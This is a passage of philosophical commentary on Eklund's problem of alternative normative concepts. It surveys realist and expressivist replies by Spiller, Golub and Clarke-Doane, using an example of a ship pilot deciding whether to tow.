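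She might instead deny that a word like "ought*" could exist. Wedgwood and Williams have argued, in different ways, that a word's role in guiding action fixes what it refers to. If so, two words with the same role cannot apply to different acts. Eklund thinks a similar problem would remain. A third port might have a whole system of concepts whose roles only roughly resemble those of ours, and we could still wonder which system to live by. He also has doubts about the premise, since it is unclear how a word's influence on action could settle what the word refers to.

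Spiller (2026), in *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, offers realists a different reply. He argues that Eklund relies on an unstated assumption about what makes one normative concept different from another, which he calls the *Fragility Assumption*. On some serious views of concepts, this assumption is false and the supposed alternatives are not alternatives, so he thinks Eklund needs to argue for it. For example, if people could share the concept of caution while differing as widely as the two ports do, the other port would just have different opinions about caution, some of which could be false. The ports would then have an ordinary disagreement, although the realist would still have to say what makes one port's opinions the true ones.

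Some expressivists think they can do better. Eklund reports a dilemma that Golub poses in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*. If the other port's concepts don't compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do compete, who is right is an ordinary normative question, and we can argue that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks why ours would be the true ones. If the world or the role of "ought" makes them true, a realist could have said the same. If calling them true only expresses our endorsement, people in the other port can endorse their own claims too, and we have not shown that reality favours us.

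Clarke-Doane takes a different expressivist route, on which the question of what to do calls for a decision, not more knowledge. The pilot can know without contradiction that she ought to tow and that she ought* to leave the ship, but she can't do both. Her deliberation ends when she forms the intention to tow. He argues that only those who identify "What ought I to do?" with "What shall I do?", and take the second to be more basic, can explain how answering the first would settle anything. Eklund considers this a quite different use of expressivism, because it gives up the idea that reality favours one answer. He also leaves open whether there might be a rival question of what to do*.

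Clarke-Doane seems right that deliberation has to end in one act or the other, but it would also end if the pilot tossed a coin. An ardent realist wants to know whether the pilot can *get it right*, and Clarke-Doane can't answer that by pointing out that she will do something. His better suggestion is that people may not need normative knowledge to decide well. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can reach him, but she doesn't also need to know that it would be good to save him. Similarly, the pilot knows that the chance of people dying is 2% if she tows and 15% if she doesn't, and that a failed tow would be her doing. She can decide on those grounds without first finding out whether "cautious" or "cautious*" is the word for what she is about to do.
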